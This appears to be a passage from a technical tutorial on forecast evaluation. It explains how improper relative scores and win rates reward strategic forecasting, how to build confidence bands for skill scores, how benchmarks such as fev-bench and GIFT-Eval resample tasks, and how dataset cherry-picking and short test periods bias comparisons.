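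Single-day Brier scores are an extreme case. A forecaster who reports 0% every day has zero loss on the first dry day, which makes the geometric mean zero. If each of ten independent days has a 30% chance of rain, it is almost certain that at least one will be dry and the forecaster will look perfect without any information about individual days. Setting a minimum of 0.01 for each ratio prevents a score of zero, but forecasters still have an incentive to report 0%. Over many days, always reporting 0% would give a relative score of about 0.05, compared with 1.63 for an honest 30%.

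The two methods that Davydenko and Fildes simulated, described earlier, show the same effect for point forecasts. In another version of their example, the first method, whose errors are mostly small but occasionally very large, has the same error variance as the second, whose errors are normally distributed:

| Measure | First method relative to the second |
|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 1.00 |
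| Mean absolute error | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean of single error ratios | 0.69 |

The first method appears 31% better on the geometric measure, but it is only 20% better on absolute error and no better on squared error.

Averaging the errors within each series before taking logarithms reduces the problem. Suppose one method always misses the building's monthly water use by 5 m³, while another misses by 1 or 9 m³ with equal probability. Both have an expected absolute error of 5 m³. If the first method is the baseline, the second method's geometric mean score over many similar series depends on how many months each series has:

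| Forecasts per series | Relative score of the erratic method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.97 |

The correct value under absolute error is 1. With one forecast per series, the erratic method seems 40% better, but with 12 it seems 3% better. As the number of forecasts grows, the average error in each series approaches its expected value. A lower score then requires a lower expected error, which is what an honest forecaster aims for.

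The threshold of about five forecasts per series that Davydenko and Fildes found isn't universal. In the water example, the bias is still 8% with five forecasts because the errors vary so much. The bias would also shrink more slowly if errors depended on each other from month to month.

### Gaming a contest and choosing a model

An improper score is most obviously a problem when forecasters know how an organiser will judge them. In *How Traditional NWS Verification Encourages “Hedging”, and a Possible Remedy*, Colin, writing from a US National Weather Service office, distinguishes between forecasting accurately and competing against a rival.

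Win rates can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose the forecast closer to the outcome wins each day, and the baseline always gives a 20% chance of rain. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% and reports it wins only when it rains, which is 30% of the time. Reporting 19% would win on every dry day, or 70% of the time, even though the report is below the baseline and the forecaster's belief is above it. Comparing average losses over many days would favour the honest report.

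Bröcker and Smith argue that proper losses matter even if nobody responds to incentives. If outcomes follow a forecast distribution, no other distribution should have a lower expected loss. They call this internal consistency, and it depends only on the loss.

An analyst who ignores it can choose a bad model. Suppose it rains on 300 of 1,000 days. One model gives a 30% probability every day and another gives 3%, while the baseline is again 20%:

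| Measure | Model with 30% | Model with 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.210 | 0.283 |
| Average of the daily ratios | 1.80 | 0.46 |
| Ratio of the average Brier scores | 0.95 | 1.29 |

Judging by the daily ratios, the analyst would choose the second model and systematically underestimate the chance of rain. Software that adjusted a constant forecast to get the best average ratio on these data would arrive at 2.6%, the same figure a strategic forecaster would report. Minimising the average Brier score would lead to 30%.

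*On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* distinguishes hedging before a forecast is issued from relabelling forecasts once the results are known. A contest organiser can discourage hedging by announcing a proper loss. An analyst who tunes a model on past outcomes can still overfit them, even with a proper loss, so the final comparison needs new data.

### Keeping the incentive right

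The simplest precaution is to compute each ratio from many independent cases. Computing a separate ratio for each series, week or location leaves fewer cases in each, which makes the distortion stronger. But combining cases lets those with large losses dominate the total.

A fixed denominator is safer when there are only a few cases. The analyst can calculate it from past data and take the arithmetic mean of the scaled losses. A geometric mean of individual scaled losses would bring back the problem with logarithms.

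Researchers have also designed adjusted scores that stay proper. Murphy identified strictly proper standardised versions of the Brier score, and Bolin and Wallin propose a way to standardise proper scoring rules that accounts for differences in predictability and keeps them proper.

*Properization* offers a more general fix. The analyst converts each stated forecast into the report that would be best for someone who believed it, then scores that report. In the rain example, the analyst would change a stated 30% to 2.6% before calculating the ratio, so the forecaster would have no reason to do so themselves. But the adjusted score barely separates good forecasts from mediocre ones. If the true probability is 30%, the expected relative score is 0.457 for a stated 30% and 0.459 for a stated 20%.

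Analysts can also publish the average proper loss for each series alongside the relative scores. If a model has a better average of single-case ratios but a worse average Brier score on the same cases, as in the example with 1,000 days, the averaging method probably explains the disagreement. Murphy considered using one scoring rule to obtain forecasts and another to evaluate them. A contest could do this by awarding prizes according to a proper loss and using the skill score only to describe the results.

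## How certain is a difference between relative scores?

A relative score is calculated from a limited set of periods and series, and the ranking of two models can reverse if either set changes. Analysts measure the uncertainty from the choice of periods by resampling periods, and the uncertainty from the choice of series by resampling series or tasks. Resampling doesn't correct for a biased choice of datasets or for short test periods, which tend to make a model look worse than it is.

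### Other periods and other series

Suppose the building manager tested models P and Q over 24 months, and their MAEs for electricity were 400 kWh and 480 kWh, as given earlier. The manager wants to know whether P would also have the lower MAE in the same building over the next 24 months. A company that owns thousands of buildings wants to know whether P would have the lower MAE in its other buildings.

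These questions need different data. Ten years of records from one building would help the manager a lot and the company very little. One month of records from each of a thousand buildings would help the company more, but if that month was unusually mild, it was probably mild for many of the buildings.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

For one series and two forecasts, the standard method is a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. The analyst calculates the difference in loss for each period, $d_t=L(q_t,y_t)-L(p_t,y_t)$, where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the two forecasts, and divides the average difference by its standard error:

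$$z=\frac{\bar d}{\text{se}(\bar d)}$$

If the forecasts are equally good and the test period is long, $z$ is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is therefore significant at the 5% level. The test requires only that the average difference is approximately normal and that the analyst can estimate its standard error, regardless of how the forecasters made their forecasts.

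P's average lead on electricity is 80 kWh. If the monthly differences have a standard deviation of 250 kWh and are independent, the standard error is 250/√24 = 51, and the 95% confidence interval for P's lead runs from −20 to 180 kWh. Q could therefore be the better model.

Losses are often correlated over time, because a cold winter or a recession affects several periods in a row. If the correlation between one month's difference and the next month's is 0.5, and it halves with each additional month, the variance of the average is about three times what it would be without correlation. The interval then runs from −93 to 253 kWh.

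The same method works for a relative score. Let $L_t$ and $B_t$ be the losses of the model and the baseline, $r$ the observed relative score and $R$ the true one. In a long test period,

$$r-R\approx\frac{1}{E[B]}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(L_t-R\,B_t)$$

If the two forecasts are equally good, $R=1$ and the terms in the sum are the same loss differences as in the Diebold–Mariano test. An interval for the skill score therefore leads to the same conclusion about equal accuracy as the test. Pohle and colleagues prefer the interval because it also gives the range of percentage improvements that fit the data, while researchers using the test usually report only a p-value.

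### Many comparisons at once

Most evaluations cover several horizons, variables or models. If an analyst calculates 24 90% intervals, about two will miss their true values on average. If the misses are independent, the chance that all 24 intervals contain their true values is 0.9²⁴, or 8%. Someone who searches a large table for significant results will therefore usually find some, even if no model has any skill.

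Pohle and colleagues solve this with simultaneous confidence bands, which are sets of intervals wide enough to contain all the true skill scores together with a chosen probability. They calculate them in four steps:

1. They cut the test period into overlapping blocks of consecutive dates and draw blocks at random, with replacement, until they have a new test period of the original length. Each date keeps its losses for every model, variable and horizon.
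2. They recalculate all average losses and skill scores from the new test period.
3. They repeat this many times and take the standard deviation of each skill score across the repetitions.
4. They multiply each standard deviation by a factor that depends on the number of skill scores, and add and subtract the result from the original score.

Drawing blocks instead of single dates preserves most of the correlation over time. The recommended block length is three times the fourth root of the number of dates, with the root rounded down. For 116 quarters, this gives blocks of nine quarters, so each new test period consists of 13 blocks, with the last one cut short.

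The simplest way to choose the factor in step 4 is the Bonferroni correction. To keep the total chance of an error at 10% with 24 intervals, each interval can have only a 0.1/24, or 0.4%, chance of missing the true value. This raises the factor from 1.64 for a single 90% interval to 2.87, which makes the intervals 74% wider. The factor grows slowly as more intervals are added, reaching only 3.66 for 400 skill scores.

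The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the skill scores are correlated, because their errors then tend to occur together. An alternative, the sup-t band, takes the largest standardised error in each repetition and uses the 90th percentile of these values as the factor. It has exactly the right coverage in very long test periods. Pohle and colleagues still recommend Bonferroni for time series, because resampling underestimates the standard deviations when losses are correlated over time, and the extra width of the Bonferroni band partly makes up for this.

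They tested the bands on simulated losses from 25 equally good forecasts. One forecast served as the baseline, so the true skill of the other 24 was zero. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulations in which all 24 intervals contained zero, for a target of 90%:

| Correlation between successive losses | Periods | Separate intervals, single dates | Separate intervals, blocks | Bonferroni band, blocks |
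|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 27% | 25% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 400 | 3% | 20% | 87% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 0% | 16% | 81% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0% | 9% | 62% |

When losses are not correlated over time, separate intervals contain all 24 true values more often than the 8% calculated above, because the skill scores share a baseline and their errors are therefore correlated. This is still far below the target, and when losses are correlated over time, intervals based on resampling single dates almost never contain all the true values. The Bonferroni bands come close to the target with 400 periods, but they are too narrow with 100 periods and strongly correlated losses. Correlation over time also affects the interval for a single skill score. With 100 periods and a correlation of 0.6, 90% intervals based on resampling single dates contained the true value in 57% of simulations, compared with 78% for intervals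 based on resampling blocks.

### Two applications

Pohle and colleagues first applied the bands to the two economic models described earlier. The test period was 1991 to 2019, with forecasts up to eight quarters ahead. The skill scores of the model with changing parameters, with the fixed-parameter model as the baseline, were:

| Forecasts | Skill, mean forecasts | 90% band | Skill, probabilistic forecasts | 90% band |
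|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables and horizons | 1.8% | −14.4% to 18% | 6.2% | −2.3% to 14.7% |
| All variables, one quarter ahead | 13.4% | 0.3% to 26.5% | about 15% | 5.6% to 23.8% |
| GDP growth, one quarter ahead | 5.4% | −12% to 22.7% | 4.9% | −3.9% to 13.7% |
| Interest rate, one quarter ahead | 32.2% | 11.1% to 53.2% | 33.2% | 16.3% to 50.2% |

Neither overall gain is statistically significant at the 10% level, even with 29 years of data, but this does not mean the two models are equally good. For mean forecasts, the data are compatible with anything from an 18% improvement to a 14% deterioration. The band for probabilistic forecasts is about half as wide and makes a large deterioration unlikely.

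The gains are clearer at short horizons, especially for the interest rate. The bands for single variables hold jointly for all 24 combinations of variable and horizon, so singling out the interest rate after seeing the results is valid. With separate intervals, the best of 24 results could easily have been luck. The overall figure is lower partly because estimated skill declines at longer horizons. Long horizons probably also have more weight in the total, because errors usually grow with the horizon.

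The second application compares Pangu-Weather, an AI model trained on past weather data, with a baseline, the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The ensemble runs a physical simulation of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. Pangu-Weather gives a single forecast, so the researchers used two methods to turn its output into probabilities. One, EasyUQ, uses past forecasts and outcomes to estimate how far the temperature tends to be from the forecast. The other adds random noise to the starting conditions and runs the model repeatedly.

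Pangu-Weather and the ECMWF ensemble were compared by CRPS for temperatures across Europe in 2022, at 31 horizons up to 186 hours ahead. When EasyUQ was used to express uncertainty, Pangu-Weather was significantly better than the ensemble up to about 100 hours ahead and worse beyond about 150 hours, with no significant difference in between. When random noise was used instead, it was competitive only for the first 24 hours and never significantly better. The underlying AI model was the same in both cases, so the method of expressing uncertainty made a large difference.

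These results come from a single year of weather, 2022. Resampling 12-day blocks from that year can show how much the scores depend on particular weeks, but not how they would differ in a year with, say, a much colder winter. The researchers also mapped the skill at 35,200 locations, but they treat those maps as exploratory because the theory behind the bands assumes far fewer skill scores than dates.

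### Resampling tasks

Benchmark designers usually want to know whether a result would hold for other series. For fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues therefore resample tasks instead of dates. They draw 100 tasks with replacement from the original 100, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all, and recalculate the win rate and skill score of one model against another. They repeat this 1,000 times and use the range of the middle 95% of results as the confidence interval.

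Both models' losses on a task stay together when the task is drawn, which makes the comparison paired. Some tasks offer much more room for improvement over the baseline than others, and this affects all good models in a similar way. Suppose the logarithms of two models' relative scores each have a standard deviation of 0.4 across 100 tasks, with a correlation of 0.95 between the models, and that the first model's geometric mean loss is 5% lower. The intervals for the difference are:

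| Method | Standard error of the log ratio | 95% interval for the first model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | 0.013 | 7% lower to 3% lower |
| Unpaired | 0.057 | 15% lower to 6% higher |

For the same reason, checking whether two models' separate intervals overlap is not a reliable way to compare them. In this example, each model's score is uncertain by about 8% in either direction, so the intervals overlap heavily, yet the paired comparison clearly favours the first model. Pohle and colleagues also warn against this check and recommend calculating one model's skill directly against the other.

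In fev-bench, Chronos-2 is significantly better than every other model on the quantile loss. Its geometric mean loss is about 8% lower than that of TiRex, which comes second. TiRex's loss is only 0.7% lower than that of TimesFM-2.5, and Shchur and colleagues conclude that either could come second in a slightly different benchmark. On the 20-task subset described earlier, TimesFM-2.5 has a higher skill than TiRex, 44.0% to 43.4%.

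An interval from resampled tasks also reflects some of the uncertainty about other periods. Luck on a task with a short test period adds to the variation between tasks, which widens the interval. But this works only if luck on one task is independent of luck on the others. If many tasks cover the same unusual months, we can't learn how the models would do in normal times by resampling them.

### Related tasks

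Resampling single tasks treats each one as separate evidence, but many tasks in a benchmark are related. In fev-bench, four tasks use the same electricity generation data from Texas at hourly, daily, weekly and monthly intervals. Six use data on COVID-19 in the UK, and 15 come from one collection of cloud computing records. A model that does well on one of these tasks will probably do well on the related ones.

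The effect on the interval can be large. If tasks come in groups of $k$, and the log ratio of two models' losses has a correlation of $\rho$ between tasks in the same group, the variance of the average is larger than for independent tasks by a factor of

$$1+(k-1)\rho$$

With 25 groups of four tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5. The 100 tasks then contain as much information as 40 independent ones, and the correct interval is 58% wider than one that ignores the groups.

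Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) deal with this by resampling groups of tasks in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, which tests whether a forecasting model with a standard neural network design can match specialised ones. The 97 tasks in GIFT-Eval come from 55 combinations of dataset and time step, of which 21 appear at three horizons each and 34 at one. The researchers resample these combinations, keeping the horizons of each one together. They do not report intervals without this grouping, so the size of the correction is unknown. The correction may also be too small, because they treat hourly and daily versions of one dataset as independent.

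Some of their results for CRPS are below. A ratio below 1 favours the first model. The "extended" version of their model had the same design but more varied training data, and neither version had seen the data in TIME:

| Benchmark | Comparison | Ratio of geometric means | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | Standard version and Chronos-2 | 0.995 | 0.965 to 1.022 |
| GIFT-Eval | Standard version and TimesFM-2.5 | 0.985 | 0.958 to 1.012 |
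| TIME | Standard version and Chronos-2 | 1.013 | 0.997 to 1.030 |
| TIME | Extended and standard versions | 0.988 | 0.977 to 0.997 |

The last two differences are almost the same size, but only the last is significant. The two versions share a design and much of their training data, so they probably do poorly on the same tasks, which makes the paired comparison more precise. A fixed rule, such as ignoring differences below 2%, does not account for this.

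The GIFT-Eval intervals also show how large a difference is likely to be between models that the benchmark cannot separate. The standard version's loss is unlikely to be more than about 4% lower or 2% higher than that of Chronos-2. But Wen and colleagues trained each version only once, so their intervals do not include the variation from retraining with a different random start. The intervals also do not account for the number of comparisons.

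### Variation between tasks

A precise average does not mean that a model does equally well everywhere. Wen and colleagues ranked 14 models on each GIFT-Eval task by CRPS. Four of the leading models had these ranks:

| Model | Best rank | Middle half of ranks | Median rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1 | 2 to 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Wen and colleagues' standard version | 1 | 2 to 7 | 5 | 14 |
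| TimesFM-2.5 | 1 | 3 to 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Timer-S1 | 1 | 2 to 8 | 5 | 13 |

Each of these models came first on at least one task and last or second to last on another. Some of the low ranks may reflect small differences, because several models can have nearly the same loss on a task. But the relative scores also vary widely. The standard version's scores against the seasonal naive forecast have a geometric mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.20 across tasks.

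More tasks would make the average more precise but would not reduce this spread. A company with one important series therefore learns little from the overall ranking and would do better to test several leading models on its own data.

One or two tasks can also easily change the average over a small group. Wen and colleagues compared three versions of their model that differed only in how many consecutive values they combined into one input. Over all 97 tasks, the relative MASE ranged only from 0.714 to 0.724. On the seven tasks with monthly or longer time steps, it ranged from 0.823 to 0.906, and the middle setting was the worst. Most of this pattern came from two of the seven tasks, so the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

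### Choosing the datasets

If every leading model comes first on some tasks, a researcher can make any of them look best by choosing those tasks. Suppose a new model beats its rival on only 30 of 100 tasks. There are 27,405 sets of four tasks on which it wins every time. A random choice of four tasks would produce such a set less than 1% of the time, but a researcher who has seen the results can always choose one.

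*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) finds that the choice of datasets can significantly distort how well a model seems to perform, even as the number of datasets grows. The paper defines cherry-picking as choosing a few datasets that may not represent the wider range, whether deliberately or at random. Researchers often use only a few datasets for innocent reasons, such as limited computing power.

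*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives an extreme example from the related field of time series classification. It introduces a deliberately silly method that deletes the first quarter of every series before comparing it with others. The method beat the standard one on all 20 datasets picked for the purpose, but it was clearly not an improvement on the whole archive. According to the paper, outsiders can hardly ever tell whether a researcher chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

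Confidence intervals do not protect against this. The silly method would win on all the datasets in every resample of those 20, so the 95% interval for its win rate would run from 100% to 100%. Resampling measures only how much the result depends on which of the chosen datasets are drawn, so it cannot account for the datasets the researcher left out.

The same limit applies to honest benchmarks, although less severely. Shchur and colleagues chose their tasks to represent common uses of forecasting rather than sampling them at random from all forecasting problems, so their intervals are most informative about benchmarks with a similar mix of tasks.

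### Bias in short test periods

Wheatcroft, whose other objections to skill scores came up earlier, also points out that they are biased in small samples. Suppose a model and a baseline are equally good, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. With $N$ forecasts, the model's relative MSE has an expected value of $N/(N-2)$, so its expected skill is

$$E[s]=1-\frac{N}{N-2}=-\frac{2}{N-2}$$

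The true skill is zero, but with 12 forecasts the expected skill score is −20%. The bias arises because the baseline's loss is in the denominator, so a low baseline loss raises the ratio more than a high one lowers it. If the model's loss is always 100 and the baseline's is 50 or 150 with equal probability, the ratio is 2 or 0.67, with an average of 1.33. Wheatcroft found a similar bias in simulations with the Brier score and the logarithmic score, but none in the difference between two average losses.

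Independent errors are close to the worst case for two equally good forecasts. In practice, a sudden cold spell surprises both the model and the baseline, so their errors are usually correlated. If the correlation is $\rho$, the bias shrinks by a factor of $1-\rho^2$:

| Forecasts in the ratio | Expected skill, independent errors | Expected skill, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −67% | −24% |
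| 12 | −20% | −7% |
| 24 | −9% | −3% |
| 100 | −2% | −0.7% |

Wheatcroft argues that the bias makes a test too likely to show that the baseline is superior. This concern is limited for a single ratio, because the skill score is negative exactly when the model's average loss is higher than the baseline's, and in the example each forecast has the lower average loss half the time. The bias is also small compared with the random variation. With 24 forecasts and independent errors, the bias is 9 percentage points, while the skill score has a standard deviation of 48 percentage points.

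The problem becomes serious when an analyst takes the arithmetic mean of many such ratios. Over 1,000 independent series with 24 forecasts each, the standard error of the average falls to 1.5 points, but the bias stays at 9. The analyst would confidently conclude that the baseline is better, although the two are equally good. Adding more series would narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

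A geometric mean avoids the bias in this example because the logarithm of the ratio is $\ln L-\ln B$, and both terms have the same expected value when the two losses have the same distribution. If one forecast's errors are more erratic than the other's, the geometric mean still gives too much credit to a few near-perfect forecasts, as described earlier. Longer test periods for each series reduce both problems.
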